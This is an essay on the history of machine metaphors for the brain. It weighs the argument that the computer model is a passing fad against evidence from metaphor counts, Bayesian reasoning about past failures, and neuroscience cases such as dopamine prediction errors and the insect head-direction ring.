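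The cable equation easily passes the test of retained results and the reflex passes fairly well, but the telephone exchange added hardly anything to what people already knew about brains from anatomy.

Neuroscientists accumulated results from several machine models, but the models don't form a sequence in which each one corrects the last, as the shapes of the earth do. Thomson's equation, for example, plays no part in the telephone exchange model or in McCulloch and Pitts's neuron. It went into the physiology of single cells, where Rall later used it to show what a simple threshold unit leaves out.

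Simon would have disagreed, at least about psychology. In a letter that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, he compared his own work to relativity, which keeps Newton's physics as an excellent approximation for anything that isn't moving too fast. He had some grounds, since he took over the German psychologist Karl Duncker's method of asking people to think aloud while they solve problems. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that nobody in German or American psychology had previously explained thinking by the processes of a computer program. Sharing a method with Duncker doesn't make Duncker's theory an approximation to Simon's, and Simon had no equation that turned into Duncker's theory the way the nerve equation turns into Thomson's.

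How much a model contributed seems to have depended more on how precisely people worked out the comparison than on how closely the machine resembled a brain. Galen's vague spirits lasted 1,500 years, but physicians learned almost nothing from them. Descartes's version was specific enough for Swammerdam to test within a few years of its publication. A telephone exchange is surely more like a brain than a garden statue is, but supporters of the telephone model seldom said what an experimenter should measure.

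## Whether the discarded metaphors count as evidence against the computer

The lists behind the fad argument contain a few famous names, and each author chose names that fit the argument. To find out whether researchers in general compared the mind with their newest machines, someone has to sample their writing without knowing beforehand what the sample will show.

### Ninety years of one journal

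Gentner and Grudin, in *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, drew such a sample from Psychological Review, a major American journal. They read every article in the first issue for 1894, 1905 and every tenth year after that, up to 1975. They noted each comparison an author used to explain the mind, or some part of it, in terms of something that isn't mental, and counted it once per article. They included even worn phrases such as "mental health". If an author extended a comparison, they recorded each part separately. In 1905, William James wrote of ideas that meet a resisting idea, move under their own momentum and overcome obstacles, which made three entries.

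Of the 68 articles, 48 contained at least one mental metaphor, and the total came to 265.

| The mind compared with | Number | Example | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living beings | 23 | Ideas struggle with one another | Sharp fall |
| Places, and objects in space | 61 | Things are active against a background of consciousness | Smaller fall |
| The nervous system | 16 | Wider ideas short-circuit smaller ones | Little change |
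| Lawful systems | 80 | Part of hearing works like an electronic filter | Large rise |
| Worn-out metaphors | 71 | "Intellectual growth" | Little change |
| Anything else | 14 | | Fall |

A lawful system here means a set of parts that affect one another by fixed rules. The computer is one, but so are the telephone switchboard, algebraic equations and a body drifting through empty space.

Only 5 of the 80 comparisons with systems come from the first three issues, 1894 to 1915, but such comparisons were the largest group in the last three issues. In 1894 the telegraph was already half a century old and telephone exchanges were spreading. If psychologists habitually turned to the latest machine, the early issues should contain many comparisons with telegraphs and telephones. Instead, psychologists mostly wrote about ideas as if they were creatures, or objects in a room. This is evidence against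 the fad argument's first premise, that people in every period have explained the brain by their most advanced machine. It isn't strong evidence, because nine issues are a small sample and it was mainly physiologists, not psychologists, who compared nerves with telegraph lines.

The total number of metaphors also dipped between 1925 and 1945, when behaviourists discouraged psychologists from discussing the mind's inner workings. The total later rose above its earlier level, but the creature metaphors didn't return.

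### Why a system makes a better comparison than a fish

Gentner and Grudin think the newer metaphors were more useful for prediction because they were more systematic. *Metaphor and Knowledge Change* (Gentner and Wolff, 2000) explains this idea with the old comparison between an atom and the solar system. If the nucleus corresponds to the sun and electrons to planets, then electrons should revolve around the nucleus. In the solar system, the planets' motion is connected to the sun's pull on them, so the comparison also suggests that something pulls on the electrons. It doesn't suggest that the nucleus is hot, because the sun's heat isn't what makes the planets revolve around it.

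Some of the early metaphors in Psychological Review had no such connections. An author in 1894 wrote that memory moves more easily from a name to a person than the other way, as a fish swims more easily down to the ocean than up from it. We can't infer anything further from this, since nothing in the mind corresponds to the river. Compare an equation for learning from 1955,

θ = r/(r + i),

where r is the number of relevant features in a task, i is the number of irrelevant ones, and θ is a constant that governs how quickly people learn. With 6 relevant features and 2 irrelevant ones, θ is 0.75. If the experimenter adds 4 more irrelevant features, it should drop to 0.5. The equation also implies that r/i = θ/(1 − θ), so a measurement of θ tells the experimenter how the relevant and irrelevant features compare in number. The equation may be wrong, but an experiment could show that it is.

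Gentner and Grudin allowed that some comparisons with computers might not be of this better kind. Words such as "searching" and "retrieving" describe people as well as machines, so a theorist can use them without explaining anything. A box in a flow chart can conceal a little person who does the thinking. Gentner and Grudin agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a flow chart counts as progress only if each box does something so simple and narrow that it takes almost no intelligence.

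They warned that "we see through the metaphors of our time", though they found it tempting to conclude that psychologists had become less vague and that the current comparisons were better. Researchers who think in terms of computers may therefore not be good judges of the computer metaphor. A comparison can also be highly systematic and still be false, like the epicycles from which astronomers derived precise predictions for centuries.

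### Tools that became theories

In *From Tools to Theories*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) attributes the success of particular comparisons to the tools scientists use. He argues that scientists who use a tool every day begin to see their subject in terms of that tool, and that colleagues who also use it are more likely to accept the resulting theory.

His first examples are statistical. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists had thought that people hear a faint tone when its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. In the mid-1950s Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed instead that the mind behaves like a statistician choosing between two hypotheses, "only noise" and "noise plus a tone". The listener can make two kinds of error, a false alarm or a miss, and sets a standard of evidence according to how bad each would be. Signal detection theory, as this is called,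 has the same mathematics as a method of testing hypotheses that psychologists had recently begun to use. New data can't have inspired it, since Tanner and Swets admitted that it seemed inconsistent with much of the data they had. The theory led psychologists to collect new data by counting false alarms separately, which few had thought of doing before.

In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people work out causes by an unconscious version of the analysis of variance, a statistical technique that about 70 percent of experimental articles in psychology already used. Gigerenzer imagines Kelley living a century and a half earlier, when astronomers used similar tests to throw out suspicious observations, not to reject theories. That Kelley might have concluded that people trust their expectations and test their data against them, nearly the reverse of what the real Kelley proposed.

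Gigerenzer limits the account to a particular group of theories about the mind, though he sees parallels elsewhere, such as the astronomers who relied on mechanical clocks and came to regard the universe as a clock. Daily use is evidently not enough to turn a tool into a theory, since plenty of tools never became one. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?* (Spanish for "Tools = theories = data?"), mention the pieces of white paper that seventeenth-century Parisians used to demonstrate the eye's blind spot, the weights that early psychologists asked people to compare, and modern brain scanners.

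The computer is Gigerenzer's other main example. Simon and Allen Newell argued from the late 1950s that people think much as certain programs do, but most psychologists weren't persuaded for years. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked for the reason in the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies. One of the Center's founders, George Miller, was a prominent supporter of explaining thought as information processing, so researchers there ought to have welcomed the idea. In an average week in 1965–66 the Center's computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of which were spent on debugging and maintenance. Getting a program to work could take months. In 1969 the Center still wasn't running any simulations of thought.

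Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, says that the idea of cognition as computation became widely accepted only after psychologists could afford desktop computers and used them for their own data. Simon found this explanation convincing. He had seen the slow acceptance himself at Carnegie-Mellon University, where he, Newell and a colleague received money for computer simulation from about 1961, but most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers".

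The dates don't fit Gigerenzer's account perfectly. Apple began selling its first two computers in 1976 and 1977, but Simon estimated that the number of Carnegie-Mellon researchers in the new psychology had already started to grow around 1973. Gentner and Grudin, whose sample ends in 1975, found that computers had already overtaken other systems as a source of metaphors. Gigerenzer could reply that borrowing a few words from computing is not the same as accepting that the mind works like a program.

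Another, less cynical explanation for the delay is that psychologists without a reliable computer had no good way to test Simon's ideas, because nobody can tell what a complicated theory of thinking predicts without running it on a machine. If so, psychologists accepted his ideas at least partly because computers let them test them, much as telescopes let astronomers see Jupiter's moons, and not only because they had grown fond of computers. Simon gave a similarly practical explanation for the popularity of rival researchers who modelled thought with artificial neural networks, saying they owed much of it to being able to pass their programs around on disks.

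### Simon's objections and Newell's doubts

Simon told Gigerenzer that he welcomed the emphasis on tools but thought the case "a bit too one-sided". Engineers and mathematicians had used computers for years without seeing a model of thought in them. He thought only people already trying to describe humans as information processors could have seen it, and he had been studying how officials make decisions long before he learned to program. Tools, data and earlier ideas all contributed, and he didn't want to replace one first cause with another.

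He also rejected the word "metaphor", which was in the title of the paper Gigerenzer and Goldstein had sent him. A program that simulates thinking, he wrote, is a theory in the same sense as the differential equations of physics. Newton's equations determine where the planets will be next month from where they are now. Likewise, a program determines which moves it will consider in a given chess position, and in what order, and a psychologist can check whether a human player considers the same ones.

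If Simon is right, the computer is more than a loose analogy, and the abandonment of the catapult metaphor is little evidence against it. But a program that counts as a theory can still be a bad one. Modelling the mind on a computer can also introduce untested assumptions, as when Simon supposed that people learn one thing at a time because computers did. Gigerenzer gives a later example, a theory of speech whose components each work in isolation, like a programmer's subroutines. Programmers have good reasons to keep subroutines separate, but critics of the theory doubted that the brain works this way.

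Simon also insisted that his psychology continued older work, as relativity had continued Newton's, with "no break, but an extension". Newell was less confident about progress. His *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) commented on a conference that had presented some of the best experimental psychology of the day. He was "half and half" about it, partly delighted and partly distressed. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were asking about them, such as whether people process things serially or in parallel and whether the mind is analog or digital. The questions never seemed to get answered, and matters just became "muddier and muddier".

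One of Newell's examples was an experiment in which people hear a different series of items in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had studied the reason for 18 years, in some hundreds of papers, and another explanation had just appeared in Science. Newell was sure it wouldn't settle the matter. Psychologists carried very little from each paper into the next, and he couldn't convince himself that 300 more papers of the same quality would add up to a science of the mind.

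Newell accepted the computer model. He noted with satisfaction that nearly everything at the conference supported the view of people as information processors, and his diagnosis relied on that view. People can do the same task by different methods, as a computer can run different programs, and psychologists who average over the methods get "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". Suppose ten people each learn a word suddenly, one on the first attempt, another on the second, and so on. Their average score climbs smoothly from 10 to 100 percent, which makes learning look gradual even though it was sudden for each person.

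Newell's complaint led to his only public disagreement with Simon in 35 years of working together. Simon replied that there was a way to win the game. Retained results are one sign of progress, and Newell couldn't find many, though he had every reason to want the programme to succeed. But he was writing in 1972 about experimental psychology, so his doubts don't show how the computer model did later or in the study of neurons.

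### Why fashion is not evidence either way

Gigerenzer and Sturm say that even if psychologists took up the computer model because they had computers on their desks, as Gigerenzer argues, this wouldn't show the model to be right or wrong. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake, and chemists don't reject the structure for that reason.

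Probability theory gives the reason. Let M stand for "the model is right" and A for "researchers adopted it". The odds on M, once we learn A, are

odds after = odds before × P(A | M)/P(A | not M).

If researchers had, say, a 90 percent chance of adopting the computer model whether it was right or wrong, the fraction is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds don't change. The model's popularity is then no reason to believe it, and defenders shouldn't have cited it as one. Searle's diagnosis, that we are always tempted by the latest technology, removes that argument for the model but isn't evidence against it.

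Tests are different, because a right model is more likely than a wrong one to pass them. The philosopher David Papineau used this point to defend psychologists against the charge that fashion had misled them. He argued that they may have needed experimental support, as well as familiar tools, before they would accept the theory. Gigerenzer and Sturm think this is too simple, because some of that support would not exist without the theory. For example, psychologists began to count false alarms after they had decided that the mind works like a statistician. A tool can therefore inspire a theory that determines what data people collect, and those data can then seem to confirm the theory.

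They don't think such circles are unavoidable. They give the case for atoms as an example of good evidence. Chemists found that substances combine in fixed proportions, and others found that the structure of solids ruled out continuous matter. Scientists also became able to calculate the number of particles in a sample. These findings came from different kinds of work, and a single favourite instrument could hardly have produced them all.

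### Laudan's pessimistic induction

The fad argument also relies on a record of failure, and this part, unlike the diagnosis, could be evidence against the computer model. The best-known similar argument in philosophy is the pessimistic induction, which goes back to Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Laudan attacked the view that the terms of our best theories refer to real things and that earlier theories survive in later ones as limiting cases. He thought that for every successful theory whose terms we now take to refer to real things, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories whose terms we don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pessimists infer that today's successful theories will eventually be abandoned too.

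Laudan's argument is about theories that worked but were later discarded, such as the caloric theory. Most of the old brain models on the lists had no such success, and their failure is a poor guide to the future of a successful model. So the fad argument is weaker than Laudan's if the computer model has had real successes. Epstein claims it has had none, but if that is right, critics hardly need the old metaphors to make their case.

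Realists can reply that the useful parts of discarded theories survive, as the cable equation did. They can also reply that the induction is fallacious because it ignores base rates, meaning how common true theories were. Suppose that scientists in an early period proposed 1,000 theories, of which only 50 were roughly true, and that 80 percent of the true theories and 10 percent of the false ones passed their tests. Then 40 true theories and 95 false ones passed, so most of the theories that passed were false, even though a true theory was eight times as likely to pass. Suppose that in a later period scientists know more, and half of their 1,000 theories are roughly true. With the same tests, 400 true theories and only 50 false ones pass. We can therefore infer very little about the later period from the failures of the early one.

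This reply doesn't show that today's theories are true. If people who study the brain still propose mostly false theories, they are in something like the first period. Nobody knows what proportion of their theories are false.

Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* defends theories such as evolution, atoms and the role of germs in disease by pointing to how fast science has grown. If a field's output doubles every 20 years, about three quarters of all the work ever done in it belongs to the last 40. A list of failures from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries then covers only a small part of science. This argument gives the computer model only limited help. Neuroscientists have published far more than Galen's followers did, but Newell worried that a large number of good papers might not add up to a severe test of anything.

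### Aeroplanes, hearts and stomachs

Anyone who estimates the computer metaphor's chances of success from past cases has to decide which cases are relevantly similar. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The usual lists include only machine metaphors for the brain that everyone now rejects, so an estimate based on them could hardly predict anything except failure.

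Lists of discarded metaphors leave out the machines that nobody used. The aeroplane was one of the most exciting inventions of the early twentieth century, but it never became a model of the brain, and neither, really, did the steam engine. People preferred machines that carry signals or control movements, such as telegraphs, telephone exchanges and the garden statues Descartes described. They had some reason for their choices besides novelty, though a reasonable choice can still be wrong, as the telephone exchange was.

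The lists also omit comparisons between machines and other organs, and some of these became textbook facts. In 1628 the English physician William Harvey argued that the heart drives the same blood round and round the body. The older view was that the liver keeps making new blood and the body uses it up. In modern figures, a resting heart pushes out about 70 millilitres at each beat. At 70 beats a minute that is 4.9 litres, or roughly all the blood an adult has. No liver could replace that much every minute, so the blood must come back. (Harvey's own figures were much lower, but high enough for his argument.)

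The eye is a similar case. In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler explained that its lens throws an upside-down picture onto the retina, much as a small opening throws one onto the wall of a darkened room. Descartes later described how to see this picture by cutting away the back of an ox's eye and covering the hole with something thin and white. He wrote this within a few years of his treatise on spirits and nerves and used the same style of explanation in both, but he was right about the eye's optics and wrong about the nerves. Even the comparison with a darkened room fails beyond the retina, since nobody sits in the brain and looks at the picture.

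For balance, we should also include failed metaphors for other organs. The eighteenth-century anatomist William Hunter reportedly told students that some people took the stomach for a mill, some for a fermenting vat and others for a stew-pan, but that it was a stomach.

Psychologists also borrow from physics. *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences* (Gigerenzer, 2024) traces Freud's nervous energy to the physics of heat, which a century later also inspired the neuroscientist Karl Friston's idea of "free energy". Several theories of memory and decision-making borrow from quantum theory. If the reference class includes comparisons with physics, it should include these, and it's too early to judge some of them.

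### What the record is worth in numbers

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on the choice of cases. If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every possible success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After five failures and no successes, each p keeps a weight of (1 − p)⁵, the chance that it would have produced five failures. The average of p with these weights is

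∫ p(1 − p)⁵ dp / ∫ (1 − p)⁵ dp = (1/42)/(1/6) = 1/7,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Searle's list has five entries before the computer, if we count Freud's two systems as one: the catapult, the mill, Freud's systems, the telegraph and the switchboard. We can call a comparison successful if it ends up in textbooks with some corrections, as the heart's did. None of the five succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives the computer a 1/7, or 14 percent, chance of success. If we include the heart and the eye, two of seven succeeded, and the chance is 3/9, or 33 percent.

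The record is only a starting point, because we can also test the computer model directly. Suppose it makes two independent predictions, each four times as likely to come true if the model is right as if it is wrong, and both do. A probability of 1/7 means odds of 1 to 6. Each success multiplies the odds by 4, so they become 16 to 6, and the probability is

16/(16 + 6) ≈ 73 percent.

| Past cases we count | Successes | Starting probability | After two successful predictions |
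|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's five | 0 of 5 | 14% | 73% |
| The same without the catapult and the mill | 0 of 3 | 20% | 80% |
| Searle's five, the heart and the eye | 2 of 7 | 33% | 89% |
| Those seven and Hunter's three stomachs | 2 of 10 | 25% | 84% |

Two decent predictions outweigh the whole record of failure, whichever row we choose. But this result depends on the figure of four, which is invented. If both successes follow from a single lucky assumption, the second adds nothing and the probability in the first row stays at 40 percent. If predictions come true 80 percent of the time when the model is right and 20 percent when it is wrong, one failed prediction cancels one success and brings us back to 1/7. Someone who remembers two successes but forgets two failures will therefore be far too confident.

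The calculation also treats the model as simply right or wrong, the habit Asimov complained about. A comparison can fail by the textbook standard and still contribute something, as the telegraph comparison contributed the cable equation. Laplace's rule also treats the old models as separate attempts of the same kind, though the telegraph and the switchboard both rest on the idea that nerves are like wires.

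### Whether the old machines all pointed to the same truth

Byrnes goes further and argues that people have long grasped, at least intuitively, that the brain runs an algorithm, and that each old model was an attempt to say so rather than a separate failure. If he is right, people kept stating one idea more clearly, and the history of discarded models hardly counts against the computer.

Some of the evidence fits. In the seventeenth century, Hobbes wrote that by reasoning he meant computation, meaning adding and subtracting. McCulloch and Pitts certainly meant that networks of neurons carry out logical procedures. Even Descartes's account of a foot near a fire has an input, an output and a fixed connection between them.

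But other authors meant something else, and a few meant the opposite. Descartes attributed reasoning to an immaterial soul rather than to a mechanism. Leibniz used his mill to argue against machine models of thought. Helmholtz's telegraph carries a message without doing anything to it. Bergson used the telephone exchange to play down what the brain does. He thought that the brain adds nothing to what it receives and doesn't store memories.

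The history of calculating machines is also a problem for Byrnes. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Enlightenment thinkers did regard intelligence as a kind of calculation, and admired great minds for their arithmetic. Then de Prony got unskilled workers to calculate, and Babbage set out to replace them with a machine. People concluded that calculating wasn't thinking, rather than that machines could think. The first modern intelligence test, from 1905, contained no calculation, and psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century explained thought by associations or sudden insight. For more than a century, people who knew about mechanical calculation mostly thought it was unlike the mind, until Simon and others reversed that judgement.

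Byrnes could answer that people can get closer to a truth before they are able to state it. Nobody had a precise definition of an algorithm until the 1930s, so we can't expect Descartes to have used one. But then we find agreement between the old models because we already believe in algorithms, and someone who believed in a different theory could read the same history as leading up to that theory.

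Most of these thinkers agreed that at least some of what the brain does comes from parts that push, pull or signal to one another by ordinary physical causes. Steno believed this, and so did Descartes about everything except reason. The belief has survived every change in the machine the brain is compared to, but it isn't specific to the brain, since it is equally true of the stomach.

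## Whether computational models have predicted new facts about brains

Two successful predictions could outweigh the whole record of discarded comparisons between brains and machines, provided each was much more likely to come true if the computer model is right than if it is wrong. Many matches between models and brains don't meet that condition, either because the modellers had already seen the data or because a theory without computation predicts the same result. Lakatos gave theories credit for predicting new facts, so it matters whether each model appeared before the data as well as how closely it fits them.

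### Dopamine neurons and a formula from machine learning

The best-known case concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release into many parts of the brain. From the 1980s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons one at a time in monkeys. In one task a light came on, and the monkey touched a lever and got a drop of fruit juice. At first most of the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate just when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

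Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained this with temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the 1980s. The algorithm keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward still lies ahead. At every moment it calculates the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward at that moment and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then corrects V(now) by a fraction of δ. If δ is always zero, the predictions are right and learning stops.

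Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, to keep the sums simple.

| What happens | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice comes as a surprise | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| The light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice comes as predicted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| The predicted juice doesn't come | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Drop |

The formula matches the recordings in every row. Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded this way. Researchers call δ the reward prediction error.

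The recordings came before the model, so this match was not a prediction. Montague and two co-authors (1996) cited Schultz's papers of 1990 to 1993 as the results they wanted to explain. Montague later recalled that "somehow we tripped and guessed" the right setting (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction*, 2013). Still, Sutton and Barto had based the formula on how animals behave when they learn, not on dopamine, and engineers were using it for other purposes. Because the formula fit data it was not designed for, it deserves more credit than an extra epicycle added to make a model fit.

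The 1997 paper also predicted that if one light always comes before a second light and then juice, the burst should move to the first light. If the experimenter then leaves out the second light, firing should drop at the moment when that light would have appeared. Later work tested the formula on longer sequences. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the neurons' responses closely followed the calculated error.

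An experiment on blocking is more impressive. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and the experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the food is no surprise. This effect is called blocking. But if a burst of dopamine acts as an error signal, an artificial burst when the food arrives should make the rat learn about the sound. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this way, and the rats did learn about the sound. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes this as the confirmation of a key prediction.

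It's less clear how much the computer model contributed to this success. Dudhabhate and Costa trace the idea of prediction errors to experimental psychology. Leon Kamin discovered blocking in the late 1960s, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a rule in which learning depends on the difference between the outcome and the prediction. That rule gives the right answers for surprising, predicted and omitted juice, and together with a guess about dopamine it predicts Steinberg's result. But it treats each trial as a single event, so it can't explain why the neurons start to fire at the light. The term γV(next) − V(now), which Sutton and Barto added, explains that burst. So psychologists could have developed about half of the theory without computer science, but the part about timing came from people trying to make machines learn.

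### A circuit that takes the difference

For a long time nobody knew how a brain could calculate δ. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the mechanism in mice. They used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and in which some neurons seem to represent V. If those neurons supply V to the dopamine neurons, the formula predicts the response to any pattern of activation. In continuous time, and without any reward, it becomes

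δ = dV/dt + (ln γ)V.

A sudden rise in V should cause a burst of dopamine, and a sudden fall should cause a dip. The second term is negative whenever γ is less than 1, so dopamine should stay slightly below its normal level while V is high and steady. If the circuit only detected change, dopamine would return to normal.

The mice had never learned anything about the stimulation. Campbell and colleagues tried seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and rising and falling ramps. Dopamine followed the formula, including its slight drop during steady activation. A model of this kind explained 81 percent of the variation in dopamine release in data they hadn't used to fit it, and 69 percent of the variation in the neurons' firing. The best value of γ was 0.53 per second, which would make a reward two seconds away worth 28 percent (0.53²) of an immediate one. An earlier study of mice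 had found 0.56, but another had found about 0.9.

This is the kind of evidence needed to support the computer model. The subtraction happens at an identifiable stage, after the accumbens neurons fire and before the dopamine neurons do, and it has a function in the larger procedure. These facts count against an objection Brette could make, that the circuit only follows a physical law, as a membrane does. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary learning. When the same team trained mice with artificial dopamine release in place of a reward, the responses to the cue had the right pattern but were only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water.

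### Looking forward or looking back

The strongest challenge to the prediction-error theory comes from researchers who think animals learn by looking back from a reward to its causes. Suppose a bell rings 10 times and juice always follows, but the monkey gets juice 40 times in all. The forward probability, that juice follows the bell, is 100 percent, while the backward probability, that the bell came before the juice, is only 25 percent. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, built an algorithm that starts from the backward probability. In their account, dopamine signals to the rest of the brain that something has happened whose cause is worth learning.

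They compared the two theories in eleven tests on mice, chosen so that the predictions differed. In the simplest, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. The first drop is the most surprising, so the prediction-error theory implies that the response should start high and shrink a little. Instead it grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response didn't grow just because they were slowly learning that they liked sugar.

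Another test concerned how the response gets from the reward to the cue. In the usual version of temporal-difference learning, the moment just before the reward gains value first, then the moment before that, so the response should shift gradually backwards over many trials. Jeong and colleagues saw the response grow at the cue without this shift, though another group had recently reported one. Jeong and colleagues concluded that all eleven tests favoured their own theory.

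Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, replied with an experiment on two groups of mice that had learned that water follows odour A on 75 percent of trials. The experimenters then gave both groups the same amount of extra water. One group got it without warning and the other got it after a new odour, C. A simple backward count is the same for both groups, because odour A now came before only half of the rewards in each. But dopamine responses to odour A fell sharply in the group that had no warning, and much less in the other.

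The formula can explain the difference. The burst at odour A depends on how much the odour raises the expected reward from a moment earlier. If water may arrive at any time without warning, waiting is worth more than if an odour always comes first, because the next water could be closer. V(now) is therefore higher and δ is smaller.

This result, though, depends on how Qian and colleagues chose to have the model mouse divide up the time between trials. The model fails if it gives that time no value, as in the version Schultz and colleagues used in 1997, but succeeds if it divides the time into two states, roughly "nothing yet" and "any moment now". Jeong and colleagues had warned that modellers can assume any states they like, which makes such assumptions "currently unfalsifiable". Qian and colleagues have a partial answer. They also trained small artificial neural networks on only the odours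 and rewards the mice had received, and the networks developed similar states without anyone building them in.

Supporters of the opposing view can also add assumptions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that the mice treated odours A and C as alike because both came before water. If so, every reward in the group with warnings still followed a familiar kind of cue.

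Newer results have made both the formula and its interpretation less secure. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, paired a tone with sugar water about every minute for some mice and every ten minutes for others. The first group needed 94 pairings to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half. In the standard theory, the fraction of δ by which V changes is a free setting, and the theory gives no reason for it to be ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that the amount of information a cue gives about when the reward will come predicts an animal's behaviour better than the number of pairings. In three experiments with rats, *Dopamine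 transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* found that artificial dopamine bursts helped the animals connect events with one another but did not make the earlier events valuable in themselves.

Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference theory significantly or to abandon it. Researchers would still be modelling the brain as a computer in either case, because the main contenders are algorithms. These experiments therefore test particular algorithms but do little to test the general claim that the brain can be modelled as a computer. Still, the temporal-difference formula was precise enough for its critics to design eleven experiments against it, which nobody could have done with the model of the brain as a telephone exchange.

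### A compass in the fly's brain

Rats have neurons that fire when the animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever the rat happens to be, and that keep this up in the dark. In the 1990s several theorists, whom Chang, Huang and Lo (2023), in *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*, list, worked out what kind of network could do this. A leading proposal was a ring. Each neuron stands for a direction, excites the neurons that stand for similar directions, and inhibits the rest. In a simple version the strength of the connection between two neurons depends only on the angle a between their directions, for example

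strength = −1 + 3 cos a.

The connection strength is 2 between neurons with the same direction, 0.5 between neurons 60 degrees apart, −1 at 90 degrees and −4 between neurons with opposite directions, where positive values excite and negative values inhibit. With suitable limits on how fast each neuron can fire, one group of neighbours becomes active and silences the others. This "bump" of activity can rest anywhere on the ring because the rule is the same all the way round, so it can store any direction without input. Signals from the animal's movements then move the bump. If the animal turns at 90 degrees a second for half a second, the bump should move 45 degrees.

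The theorists already knew how the rat's neurons behaved, but they did not know the wiring. A ring here means a pattern of connections, so the neurons didn't have to lie in a circle, but in the fruit fly they roughly do. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched a bump of activity move round a doughnut-shaped structure in the fly's brain as the fly turned. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* adds that the bump stays when the fly stops, that it follows turns even in darkness, and that the connections between the neurons also match those of a ring network. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists other signs of a ring, such as that when the fly sees two competing landmarks, the bump settles on one and only occasionally switches. In 2017 Jayaraman's group used light to start a second bump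 elsewhere on the ring, and the original disappeared, as it should if distant neurons inhibit each other.

The prediction about wiring thus came some twenty years before the observation, which was made in an animal the theorists weren't trying to explain. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, found that the locust's circuit has different connections from the fly's but can also work as a ring, though it responds more slowly and tolerates more noise. However, according to *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles*, the fly's bump sometimes jumps, whereas on an ideal ring it would slide smoothly. Nobody has found the ring in the rat, the kind of animal that inspired the model. *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* notes that the detailed circuit diagram is still missing in mammals.

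A physicist could write down the same equations without mentioning computing, but we couldn't learn from the equations alone why a fly should have such a circuit or what would count as a fault in it. If we say that the ring adds up turns to keep track of direction, we know which signals should go in and that a bump pointing the wrong way is an error.

### Jeffress's delay lines

The ring theorists' model turned out to fit well with an animal they hadn't studied. Similarly, a model by the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress turned out to fit owls well, though it fit mammals less well. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, by at most about 0.6 or 0.7 milliseconds in people. By 1948 psychologists already knew that people use this gap to locate sounds, and that year Jeffress proposed how the brain might measure it.

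In one model of how the brain locates sounds, each neuron in a row fires only if pulses from both ears reach it together. A nerve fibre from the left ear runs along the row from one end, and a fibre from the right ear runs along it from the other. Pulses take time to travel, so the delay from each ear differs from neuron to neuron. If a sound reaches the right ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the neuron that fires most is the one where the pulse from the right ear travels for 0.1 milliseconds longer than the pulse from the left. At 4 metres a second, that is an extra 0.4 millimetres of fibre. The rest of the brain can then locate the sound from the position of the most active neuron.

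In symbols, let L(t) and R(t) be 1 when a pulse leaves the left or right ear and 0 otherwise. A neuron whose fibres delay the right signal by d more than the left one counts

C(d) = Σ L(t) × R(t − d),

and the answer is the d with the highest count. Engineers call this procedure cross-correlation. Jeffress didn't need a computer to think of it, but it is an algorithm by any reasonable standard.

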